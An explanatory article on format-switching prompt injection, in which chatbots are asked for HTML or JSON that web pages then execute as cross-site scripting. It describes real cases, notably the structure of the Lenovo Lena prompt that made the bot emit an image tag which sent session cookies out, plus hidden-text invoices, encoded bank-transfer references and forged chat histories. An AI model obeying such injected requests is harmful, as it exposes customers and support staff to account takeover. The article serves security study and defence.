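# Format-switching prompt injection: when a chatbot is asked for HTML or JSON and other software trusts the result

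## What the attack is and how a chatbot's answer becomes a web page

Format-switching prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM, a program that generates text in reply to text). The attacker gets the model to answer in a format such as HTML, the language of web pages, or JSON, a notation in which programs exchange data, and another program then interprets the answer when it should only display it. The request can be short and polite. For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a jacket and requests the answer in HTML. The model complies, and the shop's website renders that HTML as part of the page. If the HTML contains a script, the script runs with the same rights as the shop's own code.

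The attack is a form of prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines prompt injection as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The definition covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, which suits this case because a customer who wants HTML for a blog post types much the same request as someone looking for a vulnerability. Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile instruction, and indirect when the instruction is in something the model reads, such as a product review, which the user may not know about.

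### The path of one message

A fictional outdoor clothing shop has an assistant on its website that answers product questions. A customer asks it about the Alder jacket. A script in the page puts the question in a JSON message and sends it to a server in an HTTP POST request, the kind also used to submit web forms. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of third-party chatbot plugins, found 14 plugins that send messages this way. In eight of them, which together ran on 8,000 websites, the request carried the whole conversation so far. A chatbot can instead keep the history on the server, so that the page sends only the newest message.

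The server then assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the customer. The shop's instructions are to be courteous and to discuss only the shop's products. The server then adds the earlier messages, often some retrieved documents (here, the catalogue entry for the jacket), and the customer's question. The model receives all of this as one long text and continues it with an answer.

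The chatbot's answer is a string of characters, with no label to show whether it is prose, HTML or a database command, or whether the catalogue or the customer influenced it more. The server usually saves the string in a stored history and returns it to the browser in another JSON message, and the script in the page inserts it into the chat window. The same string may appear on a second screen days later, when a human support worker opens the conversation to deal with a complaint.

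A JSON message consists of named fields with values. The shop's server might send `{"reply": "Yes, the jacket is waterproof."}`, and the script in the page takes out the value of `reply`. JSON has rules that protect the boundary of each value. For instance, a quotation mark inside the text needs a backslash in front of it so that it does not end the value early. But JSON has no rule against the angle brackets that HTML uses, so a valid message can deliver live HTML to the page.

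### Markup, cookies and scripts

HTML is text with tags in angle brackets that control how a browser treats the text between them. The tag `<b>` starts bold type and `</b>` ends it. Other tags load images, draw forms or run scripts in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The browser receives the page as one stream of characters, in which a tag the model generated a second ago looks the same as one the shop's designer wrote last year. The browser gives both tags the same permissions, because its security rules depend mainly on the address that served the page.

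Those rights matter because of session cookies. When somebody logs in, the server gives the browser a session cookie, which is a long random value, and the browser sends it back with every later request to that site. The server treats any request with that value as coming from the person who logged in. A script in the page can read the cookie unless the site has blocked scripts from reading it. Even then, the script can send requests from the page, and the browser attaches the cookie automatically.

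Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack in which a web page runs a script that the site's owner did not put there. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) traces it to one omission: the application places outside data in its page without validating it or applying output encoding, which means rewriting special characters so that a program shows them as text and does not interpret them. The main kinds differ in the route the script takes:

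- In reflected XSS the server sends the attacker's text straight back in its response.
- In stored XSS the site saves the text, and the script runs later, when someone opens the saved page or conversation.
- In DOM-based XSS a script already in the page writes untrusted text into it. (The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's working copy of the page.)

An attack through a chatbot can fit more than one of these labels. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* uses "LLM-mediated reflected XSS" for a reply that the chat window renders at once. But in a window like the shop's, a script in the page inserts the reply, so the attack is also DOM-based. The copy in the chat history can become stored XSS when the history is opened the next day.

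The harm depends on whose browser opens the text. A customer who makes a script run only in their own chat window could have run the same script from the browser's developer tools. This is called self-XSS. The stored copy is more serious because an employee with access to other customers' records may open it next. In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Cybernews researchers described capturing a support agent's session cookies through Lenovo's chatbot.

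In security engineering, a sink is the point where a program treats text as markup, code or a command instead of data. In the shop's page, the sink is a single line of script that inserts the chatbot's reply with `innerHTML`, a property that parses a string as HTML. Another property, `textContent`, would insert the string as plain text. Ordinary replies look the same in the chat window with either property. Programs on the server have sinks too, such as a database that runs a query the model wrote.

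### One word in bold

Suppose the customer asks whether the Alder jacket is waterproof, and wants the answer in HTML with the word "waterproof" in bold. The model returns the sentence with a bold tag around the word, and how that tag is handled depends on the page.

| Behaviour of the page | What the browser's HTML parser receives | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes the tag | `The jacket is &lt;b&gt;waterproof&lt;/b&gt;.` | `The jacket is <b>waterproof</b>.` |
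| It renders the tag | `The jacket is <b>waterproof</b>.` | The jacket is **waterproof**. |

In HTML, `&lt;` displays a left angle bracket without starting a tag. Escaping the tag this way is a form of output encoding, and it makes the tag safe to display.

The second result looks better but reveals the flaw. To show the word in bold, the browser had to parse the model's text as HTML, and the same parser handles the tags and attributes that load outside images or run code. The customer's bold tag is harmless, but it has reached the sink, and a tester needs nothing more dangerous to show that the model's text can become part of the page.

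Bold type has two innocent explanations. Many chat windows accept Markdown, a shorthand in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. If the model answered with asterisks, which would be visible in the raw reply in the browser's network log, the bold word shows only that the page converts Markdown. A site may also deliberately render a few tags after sanitisation, which parses the markup and removes every element or attribute that is not on an approved list. The shop has no such step, and its developers meant the window to show plain text, so a bold word that arrived as an HTML tag proves that the page interprets markup they never meant it to.

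### Two failures that must coincide

The attack works only if the model emits active markup and a downstream component (any program that receives the model's output) interprets it. If the page escapes the markup, the customer sees some stray brackets. If the page would render any markup but the model answers in plain prose, the shop can run for months without anyone noticing the flaw. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes the model as a "payload synthesis or transformation layer" and places the XSS itself at the later step, when a browser renders the output as executable content.

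It's a bit of a stretch to call the first of these a failure, because the customer asked for HTML and got it, which is what a coding assistant is supposed to do. The shop's developer didn't want HTML, but a model has no reliable way to determine what the page will do with its answer.

Developers can also make a page escape angle brackets more reliably than they can stop a model from emitting a tag, because escaping is done by ordinary code, which does the same thing every time. The model's output depends on the wording of the request, and a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw, warns in *CWE-1426* that developers may rely on input filters and the model's training in the belief that these work better than they do. "Stop trying to build a model that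 cannot be fooled," OWASP's project leads write in the 2026 edition of their list, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). They advise building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model.

### Jailbreaks and classic XSS

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developers have forbidden. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines the attacker's aim as finding the query that maximises the probability of an undesirable output that the safety filter lets through. The paper lists insecure output handling separately, and the shop example shows why, since a sentence about a waterproof jacket contains nothing forbidden, with or without a bold tag. A jailbreak is also complete once the model produces the text, while a format-switching attack achieves nothing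 until another program interprets the output. An operator who has tested a chatbot only against requests for prohibited content has learned very little about this weakness. An attacker might still combine the two techniques, using a jailbreak to get a script from a model that declines to write one.

In classic XSS, the attacker submits the markup directly, in a search box or comment field, and the site fails to escape it. In the format-switching version, the attacker's message can be plain English with no angle brackets. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* lists four things the model may do with the markup for the attacker: generate, decode, transform or preserve it. To get harmless bold type, for example, the customer might describe the formatting and let the model write the tag (generation), or paste in a finished tag and ask the model to return it unchanged (preservation).

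A site that handles customer input carefully can still have this flaw because the model sits between the customer and the page. Its developers may escape every customer message but insert the assistant's reply raw, because they trust text from their own server. MITRE cites a real case in which a graphical interface for the ChatGPT API validated input but did not properly sanitise the model's output, which led to XSS. MITRE also compares many such vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text is stored in a database and does its damage when a program later reads it back and trusts it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier surveys of LLM security for often treating the model as the final target of an attack and overlooking how it can pass the attack on to the rest of the web application.

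### How OWASP and MITRE classify the weakness

OWASP calls the second failure improper output handling, which *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before those outputs pass to other components and systems. OWASP reasons that a user who can steer the output through a prompt has something close to indirect access to whatever the output controls. The result can be XSS in a browser or, on a server, an attacker running code of their choice. OWASP says the damage is worse when, among other conditions, the model has more privileges than its users should have or the application is open to indirect prompt injection. With indirect injection, the attack is no longer limited to self-XSS, because text planted by a stranger can produce the markup in the victim's own chat.

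The category first appeared in OWASP's 2023 list as *LLM02: Insecure Output Handling*, and the core definition is the same apart from the name. The 2025 version has more examples, including file paths and email templates built from model output, and adds missing output encoding to the conditions that increase the impact.

Both versions separate the category from overreliance, which concerns people who depend too much on the accuracy of a model's answers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also distinguishes people's trust in an answer from the technical handling of it. If the shop's assistant wrongly calls a jacket waterproof and the customer gets soaked, that is overreliance. If the page renders the bold tag in the assistant's reply, that is improper output handling, whether or not the reply is accurate. An accuracy check would miss this problem when the assistant is right about the jacket.

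OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of the list in August 2026, which moved the category from fifth place to tenth. Its current number is therefore LLM10:2026, though recent work such as the survey by Singh and colleagues still uses the 2025 numbering. Invicti, a company that sells security-testing software, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry now also covers command-line terminals that act on control codes in model output, and programs that automatically fetch outside resources the output refers to. The lower rank is weak evidence about any particular website, because the list ranks kinds of risk across the whole industry. Help Net Security reported that a vote among practitioners made up 75% of the ranking's weight and data from 6,639 incidents made up the rest.

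The flaw in the shop's chat window fits CWE-116, which covers output that a product should have encoded or escaped, with XSS (CWE-79) as the consequence. MITRE also has a broader entry, *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, for products that use a generative AI component and do not sufficiently check that its outputs fit their security, content or privacy policy. In version 4.17 of the catalogue, MITRE discourages assigning that entry to real vulnerabilities and tells analysts to look for the root cause. It suggests CWE-116 for missing encoding or escaping, and CWE-94 where the output goes straight into a component that parses and runs code. Singh and colleagues also map OWASP's category to CWE-116, together with CWE-502, which covers programs that rebuild data objects from untrusted input. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability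 database, still lists three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, including one in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, an AI programming assistant and a code editor.

Filing incidents by root cause probably lowers the count for prompt injection, because a format-switching attack can be recorded as an encoding flaw or as XSS instead. Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's 2026 top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' work on defence. That may well be right, but some incidents could also have been recorded under other names.

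## How single requests compromised customer-service chatbots

The best-described public case of format-switching prompt injection against a customer-service chatbot involves Lena, the assistant on computer maker Lenovo's website. *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), by the research team at the news site Cybernews, describes how a single message made Lena write HTML that sent session cookies to an outside server. Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports* (Willing, 2025), Lenovo had built it on Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for assembling chatbots.

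The researchers found the flaw on 22 July 2025 and told Lenovo the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the message on 6 August and had mitigated the flaw by 18 August.

### The 400-character prompt

The whole attack fitted into one message of 400 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. It had four parts:

1. An ordinary product question, such as a request for the specifications of the IdeaPad 5 Pro, a Lenovo laptop.
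2. A change of format. The researchers asked Lena to convert its answer into HTML, JSON and plain text, in a particular order.
3. Instructions for the end of the answer, which was to contain HTML for an image. The image's address did not exist. The HTML also told the browser what to do when the image failed to load: contact the attacker's server and include the page's cookies in the address it requested.
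4. Insistence. The message claimed that the image was important for the customer's decision and repeated the demand in capitals.

The attack worked only if the image failed to load. A browser tries to load an image as soon as its tag appears in the page, without waiting for a click, and the tag can have an event handler, a script that runs when something happens to the element. Here, the loading error triggered the script. An image tag is also more useful to an attacker than a script tag. Browsers never run a script tag that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, the property used in the clothing shop's chat window, as Escape, which sells automated security testing, points out. They do run event handlers on images inserted the same way. Once the browser has made its request, the attacker can read the cookies in the server's ordinary access log.

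The product question and the insistence had no technical function. The researchers attribute Lena's compliance to "people-pleasing", a tendency of models that the next section examines. But they don't report trying the message without those two parts, so the change of format and the image might have been enough.

### Three formats in the order the server expected

The oddest part of the prompt is its request for three formats. According to Cybernews, they were listed in the order in which Lenovo's web server expected to receive instructions, which ensured that the server would execute the payload correctly. More precisely, the browser executes the payload by running an event handler on an image. The server stored the HTML and delivered it in a form that the browser would interpret.

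The detail suggests that the server did more than pass on a single string. Messaging systems often carry one message in several versions. An email, for example, may contain a plain-text copy and an HTML copy, and the reader's program picks one. If Lenovo's server split Lena's reply into parts by position, the model's text determined what the system treated as HTML. A customer who knew the order could then fill the HTML part by asking Lena to write it. The researchers' later advice to companies fits this reading, since it is to validate content types at every stage so that nothing renders as HTML unintentionally.

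A simpler possibility is that the list of formats only made the model more likely to write raw HTML somewhere in its answer, and the page rendered HTML wherever it appeared. Cybernews does not describe the server's message format or explain how the researchers learned what the server expected. They could have worked it out from their own browser's network log, which any customer can open. If the server did split replies by position, a tester who only asked for a bold word in HTML could have missed the vulnerability.

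### How a request for a human exposed an employee

Lena's answer first took effect in the browser of the person who had asked for it. Lenovo's server saved the HTML in the conversation history, and when the researchers loaded the conversation, the image failed to load and the browser sent their own session cookies. At this point the attack was only self-XSS, which is useless to an attacker because the stolen cookies are their own.

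The attacker then asks to speak to a human. When a support agent opens the conversation, the agent's browser loads the history, including the HTML that Lena wrote. The image fails to load again, and this time the browser sends the agent's cookies.

The same script has different rights depending on the page it runs in. In the customer's window it can act as that customer, but in the support console it can act as an employee, whose account may give access to other customers' conversations. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the employee to follow a link or open an attachment, because opening conversations is the employee's job. The script can run before the employee reads the chat, so training staff to recognise suspicious messages would not help much.

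The support console also displays the dangerous text as a message from the company's own assistant, so the console's developers may have trusted the text and left it unescaped. Escape says that companies test support consoles less than the chat windows customers see. It also lists other features that let a second person read a conversation, such as transcript-sharing links and help buttons that show the session to an administrator.

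The attacker cannot see the employee's screen and learns that the script has run only when the cookies arrive. Security testers call this blind XSS. A tester who looks only at the customer's window can miss it, particularly if that window escapes HTML and the employee's console does not.

The Lenovo payload could steal cookies only because scripts were able to read them. Blocking that access would have stopped the theft, but not other misuse of the agent's login.

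### What Cybernews demonstrated

The researchers report that they captured session cookies when a conversation opened. They also state as fact that "once you're transferred to a real agent, you're getting their session cookies as well," but they don't say whether a Lenovo employee opened one of their test conversations, and they show no captured employee cookie. The theft of customers' cookies is therefore better established than the theft of agents' cookies, although the second follows directly if the agent's console rendered the saved HTML.

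They say that an attacker could use a stolen cookie to log in to the support system without a username or password, and might then be able to read current chats and possibly old ones. They do not claim to have used a stolen cookie themselves.

The researchers say an injected script might also change what support agents see, record their keystrokes, redirect them to a fake login page, show them false error messages or steal data. Any script running in a page can do these things without a further flaw. There is much weaker support for the suggestion that an attacker might run system commands, install backdoors and move to other computers on the network. A browser normally prevents a script in a web page from running commands on the computer, so the attacker would need a second weakness, such as a server program that executes the model's output. Cybernews names no such weakness, and says of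 these possibilities: "We didn't attempt any of this."

Some later accounts do not make this distinction clear. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) opens with a sentence that groups cookie theft, movement through corporate networks and backdoors as things Lena could be steered into enabling. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, lists "execution of malicious code" among the results. That phrase is accurate for a script running in a browser, but a reader could easily take it to mean code running on Lenovo's servers.

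Lenovo confirmed the basic finding in a statement to Cybernews. It said it had recently learned of "a chatbot cross-site scripting (XSS) vulnerability", assessed the risk and taken corrective action. It thanked the researchers for a disclosure that let it "deploy a solution without putting our customers at risk". In the statement, Lenovo did not explain what it had changed or mention the support agents, who were the more valuable target. ITPro asked Lenovo for comment but had received no reply by publication.

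CPO Magazine notes that it is unclear whether criminals used the flaw before Lenovo fixed it, and Cybernews does not say how often the prompt worked. Even a low success rate would be enough, because an attacker needs only one malicious reply in the chat history before asking for a human agent.

### Yellow.ai and the disputed demo

In September 2025 Cybernews published a similar finding about Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots to businesses including Sony, Hyundai, Domino's and Logitech. The researchers got the chatbot on Yellow.ai's own website to produce HTML and JavaScript. The attack then followed the same steps as the one on Lenovo. According to Daily Security Review's *Security Flaw in Yellow.ai Chatbot Allowed Cookie Theft and Account Hijacking*, the system saved the reply in the conversation history, and when a support agent opened the chat, the agent's browser ran the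 code and sent the session cookies to the attacker. The attack took a few simple prompts, compared with one for Lenovo.

Cybernews called the flaw reflected XSS, but it is also stored XSS because it reaches the support agent through the saved history. A security team that relied on Cybernews's label might test only the live reply and not the support agent's console.

Yellow.ai did not acknowledge the researchers' report, but it changed the chatbot so that any code in a reply appears as plain text. Daily Security Review says a risk remains because the chatbot would still explain how to write harmful code. That risk concerns what the chatbot should be allowed to explain and has little bearing on this attack, since code that the browser displays as text cannot steal a cookie.

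The researchers said it was unclear whether the chatbots used by Yellow.ai's clients had the same flaw, but SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* described the affected chatbot as one that Sony, Domino's and Hyundai use. After Willing's article appeared, Yellow.ai told the publication that the researchers had attacked an experimental demo widget on its corporate website, and that its production environment had different security configurations.

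If that is right, the finding is little evidence about the chatbots that Sony's or Hyundai's customers use. But Yellow.ai did not say, at least in the note added to the article, whether its production chatbots escaped HTML at the time, or whether its own staff opened conversations from the demo. A demo connected to a real support console would expose real employees. Yellow.ai's clients would have had to test their own chatbots to find out whether they were vulnerable.

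### ChatterMate and attacks that need no model

ChatterMate, a framework for building AI chatbots without writing code, had a flaw listed as CVE-2026-24399 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register of software flaws. According to MITRE's *ChatterMate has Stored Cross-Site Scripting (XSS) via Chatbot Input Execution* (2026), versions 1.0.8 and below accepted and executed HTML and JavaScript entered as chat input. The example is an inline frame, a tag that embeds one page in another, with a script in place of the embedded page's address. The script could access login tokens in the browser's local storage, as well as cookies. Version 1.0.9 fixed the problem.

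The flaw has a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects that anyone can attack over the network without an account, although a victim has to do something, such as open a page. GitHub, which issued the record, supplied the score. The US government's page on the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-24399 Detail* (2026), shows no assessment of its own. The score doesn't measure whether anyone has used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" two days after publication.

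ChatterMate may not belong with Lenovo and Yellow.ai. The script is entered as chat input, and the record does not specify whether the model repeated it in a reply or the chat window simply rendered the visitor's own message. The attack would be format-switching prompt injection only if the model repeated the script. Otherwise it would be classic XSS, with no role for the model.

Flaws in two plugins for WordPress, a widely used system for running websites, show how closely the classic kind of attack can resemble the Lenovo one. WPScan's *GeekyBot* (2026) reports that a script typed into that plugin's chat message field ran when an administrator opened the Chat History page. Wordfence's *WPBot &lt;= 8.4.9* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 7.2, that let visitors without an account put a script into a saved conversation. Neither attack needs a model to produce the script, so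 an operator who responded to the Lenovo case only by teaching the chatbot to refuse requests for HTML would still be open to both.

In Discourse, which is forum software, the model's output does cause the problem. Some forums use a language model to sort posts for moderators, and the review queue showed the model's text without adequate sanitisation. An attacker could write a post that manipulated the model into producing markup, which ran when a moderator or administrator looked at the flagged post. The attacker didn't have to ask for a human, because the forum sends flagged posts to one. OSV's *Discourse has Stored XSS in AI Triage Automation* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 5.1 under CVSS version 4.0, so the number isn't directly comparable with ChatterMate's.

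### Shared links and payment references

Genspark, an AI assistant for the general public, let users share a conversation through a link. In December 2025, a security researcher asked it to repeat a line of HTML without changing it or marking it as code. *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, by vuvannam12082005, reports that the script in that line ran immediately, again after a reload, and again when the researcher opened the shared link in a private browser window. The researcher also displayed session cookies and a fake login page. The test used Gemini 3 Pro, one of several models that Genspark offered, and the researcher thought that others, such as Claude, were less likely to comply. If so, switching models could change the test result without making the page any safer.

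The write-up calls the flaw "wormable", a word security researchers normally use for attacks that spread by themselves. The script ran for anyone who opened the link, but the researcher did not show it spreading by creating new infected conversations in a victim's account. Genspark confirmed the problem within a day of the report, deployed a fix before the end of December and rewarded the researcher with a month of its premium service.

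Escape reported that it had found stored XSS, a few weeks apart, in the customer-facing chats of two unrelated companies. Both chats converted the model's Markdown to HTML and let raw HTML through without sanitising it. Escape does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the findings, and it was advertising the testing product that it used to find the flaws. However, its technical explanation is detailed and consistent with the other cases.

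The most serious case of 2026 is described in *Banking AI XSS* (2026), in which the security firm Positive Security tested the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up transactions and add beneficiaries, the people an account holder pays. The tester asked it to add a beneficiary whose name was an image tag, and when the assistant repeated the name, the page rendered the tag. A filter blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common way worked. The tester had a script running in the bank's web application within two minutes of first using the chatbot. A later version of the script used the customer's login to fetch an email address from the bank's systems and send it to an outside server. According to the firm, only multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) still prevented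 an attacker from emptying the account.

This was still self-XSS, so Positive Security looked for ways an outsider could supply the markup. One was a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, which the model could read but the customer could not see. The script ran when the customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary. The other was the reference text of a bank transfer. In SEPA, the European payment system, a reference can hold only 140 characters and cannot contain the angle brackets that HTML needs. The firm replaced the forbidden characters with abbreviations, split the text across two one-cent payments and included an instruction to decode it. The model turned the abbreviations back into HTML.

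The evidence for the invoice attack is stronger than for the transfer attack. In the transfer video, the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own chat message because they were wary of sending many test payments through a live banking system. They believe a customer's request to list the month's transactions could trigger the attack, but the video does not show it working from the payment references alone.

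The bank at first classified the flaw as affecting only the user who triggered it, and Positive Security had to explain why that was wrong. The firm reported the problem on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged the report on 15 July and fixed the flaw within hours. During the tests, the assistant had forwarded one conversation to a human support agent. The testers did not check whether the agent's screen rendered the HTML, so the bank may have had the same weakness as Lenovo.

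CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* covers security testers' published findings about the train operator's chatbot. Quarkslab, a security company, has also described an attack through insecure output handling. The table compares the cases above. The evidence in each case comes from researchers or vulnerability records, and none involves confirmed criminal use.

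| Case | Who made the request | What the model emitted | Where software interpreted it | Who was exposed | What the finders showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, 2025 | A customer | HTML image with an error handler | Chat window and, by the researchers' account, the support console | The customer, then a support agent | Capture of session cookies; no login with them and no system commands |
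| Yellow.ai, 2025 | A website visitor | HTML and JavaScript | Chat on the company's own site; support console in the reported chain | Support agents; effect on clients unknown | Script execution and a route to cookie theft; the company says it was a demo |
| ChatterMate, 2026 | Anyone using the chat | Unclear; the script may have come straight from the visitor | A browser showing the chat | Whoever opened the content | A flaw in versions below 1.0.9, with a score of 9.3 |
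| GeekyBot and WPBot, 2026 | A visitor without an account | Nothing; the attack needs no model | Saved conversations | Administrators (GeekyBot); anyone opening the page (WPBot) | Stored XSS |
| Discourse, 2026 | The writer of a forum post | Markup in the model's text about the post | Moderators' review queue | Moderators and administrators | Stored XSS, with a score of 5.1 |
| Genspark, disclosed 2026 | A user | An exact copy of the user's HTML | Chat page and shared link | Anyone who opened the link | Script execution and readable cookies; no self-spreading |
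| Escape's two companies, 2026 | A user, or text the model reads | Markdown containing raw HTML | Chat page | Later readers of the transcript | Stored XSS, by the vendor's own account |
| Business bank, 2026 | A customer, an invoice or a payment reference | HTML inside a beneficiary's name | The bank's web application | The customer; support agents untested | Use of the customer's login to fetch and send out data |

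## Why a model agrees to change format and why filters miss it

A request for HTML usually succeeds because it is an ordinary request, and AI companies train their models to follow instructions about format. Many software companies need models to do this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, mentions developers whose own programs read the model's output and who typically need it in a precise format. A model that ignored format instructions would be useless to them.

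A request for HTML relies on the model's training rather than working against it, as a jailbreak does. *When AI Meets the Web*, by a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives "print 10" as an example of an instruction that looks harmless but can do damage because of the application around the model.

### How the instruction hierarchy treats a request for HTML

AI companies use a defence against prompt injection called the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to rank instructions by their source. The training uses examples in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions and the model declines. The model then gives more weight to the developer's text than to the user's, and more to the user's than to anything from a tool or a retrieved document.

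OpenAI publishes its ranking, which has five levels of authority and a category with none:

1. **Root:** fixed rules that nobody can override, most of them prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets for particular products or groups of users.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the company that built the application, such as the clothing shop.
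4. **User:** requests from the person in the chat.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that a user can override merely by implication.
6. **No authority:** quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages.

A model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. The customer's request for an HTML answer about the Alder jacket endangers nobody, so no root rule applies. A polite HTML sentence about the jacket also follows the shop's instructions to be courteous and discuss only its products. The usual answer format is only a default, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists format, along with tone and depth, among the things users and developers can explicitly change. A model that follows these rules should therefore write the HTML.

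Under OpenAI's rules, a request also fails if it conflicts with the "implied intent" behind a higher instruction. The shop's developer did not intend customers to put markup into the page, but the model would have to infer this from a system prompt that does not describe it. OpenAI concedes that a model running inside another company's application "has no way of knowing" how its messages relate to what the end user sees. For example, the same HTML might go to a code editor that displays it as text. If the developer had written that replies appear in a plain-text window, the model would have had a reason to decline.

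The ranking describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match it. The company also revises the document regularly, and in December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. OpenAI tests for obedience with a published set of 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document, including the rule that a model must try to follow every instruction that applies. Under that rule, refusing the jacket request would be a mistake.

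This reasoning explains why a model agrees to change format, but not why it would include everything an attacker might want in the HTML. The Lenovo prompt also asked for an image that would send cookies to an outside server. A model could recognise that as suspicious without knowing anything about the page, and some models probably would. Even if the model refused, the page would still render the harmless bold tag, so it would remain vulnerable to any later request that disguised its purpose better.

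The hierarchy should help more against indirect injection. If a stranger hides a request for HTML in a product review, the model should ignore it as quoted text with no authority. This works only if the application labels the review correctly. *When AI Meets the Web* found that 15 of the 17 plugins it studied could collect text from a website without separating the owner's words from those of visitors. Seven plugins then passed the collected text to the model as system messages, which gave a stranger's review the same rank as the developer's instructions. The team also questioned chatbots on a random sample of 100 online shops and found 13 already drawing on customer reviews.

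### What real system prompts restrict

Operators tend to see the system prompt as the place to control a chatbot, and most use it to set limits. The UCSB team tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin in its sample, and succeeded with 219. About 97% of the extracted prompts told the chatbot to reject questions outside its intended scope.

The prompts were also very similar. About three-quarters closely followed a template from the plugin's developer or another public source, and 31% were exact copies. *When AI Meets the Web* reprints the four main templates. They tell the chatbot to stay in its role, rely on the information supplied and turn away unrelated questions, but none mentions HTML, Markdown or any other output format. Website owners who changed a template most often added a name for the chatbot, details about the organisation, a request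 for the visitor's contact information or a particular tone. Other plugins may have different templates, but these show that a prompt can contain many prohibitions without covering requests for HTML.

A developer can add the missing rule. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Spiros Tsigkopoulos and Christoforos Ntantogian suggest a rule against "rendering HTML or JavaScript code" as a defence against XSS. Strictly, the rule should forbid the model to write HTML, since the browser does the rendering. Such a rule takes almost no effort to add and gives the model a higher-priority instruction that conflicts with the customer's request.

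Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian nevertheless call prompt rules a guardrail and warn against treating them as the real security boundary. How well a rule works depends on how the model applies it to hostile text, which the application cannot control. When they tested a different attack that used server requests, a stricter prompt protected one model but made another more vulnerable. Some products also cannot use the rule because their developers want markup. Eurostar's chatbot, for example, had a system prompt that asked for HTML.

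### What the UCSB experiments measured

*When AI Meets the Web* has the most detailed figures on how far system prompts and the instruction hierarchy protect customer-facing chatbots. It covers 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without much technical knowledge. Seven were made for WordPress and ten worked on any site. The researchers searched a public archive of web pages and found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025.

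In the eight plugins that sent the conversation history with each new message, the server did not check whether anyone had changed it. A visitor could therefore add messages that appeared to come from the chatbot and, in seven of the eight, from the developer. The visitor's words then ranked too highly in the hierarchy because the plugin had labeled them falsely.

When the researchers asked chatbots on live websites for their system prompts, 1% complied. With a forged message in the conversation history, 55% or 56% complied, depending on the message's supposed sender.

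The team then built its own copy of a typical shop chatbot, with 35 product pages from a company that sells water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran each combination of model, system prompt and attack ten times. Besides trying to extract the system prompt, they tested two kinds of misuse:

- **Task hijacking** meant getting the chatbot to do unrelated work, in this case a small programming exercise.
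- **Tool hijacking** meant getting it to misuse a connected program. The chatbot could send notifications to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the attack tried to make it post an outsider's link in a channel that all employees could see.

Each attack ran against three system prompts. The weak one told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The hardened one forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role, and the strictest also explicitly banned programming.

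The researchers report that forged history made attackers three to eight times as successful at getting unintended behaviour. Attackers got chatbots to do unauthorised tasks such as programming in 25–100% of cases when a plugin let them forge messages, against 0–25% when they could only type as a user. The table gives average success rates across models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

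| Attack and system prompt | Forged developer message | Forged chatbot message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task, weak prompt | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Programming task, hardened prompt | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Programming task, programming banned by name | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Slack misuse, weak prompt | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Slack misuse, hardened prompt | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Slack misuse, programming banned by name | 60% | 71% | 37% |

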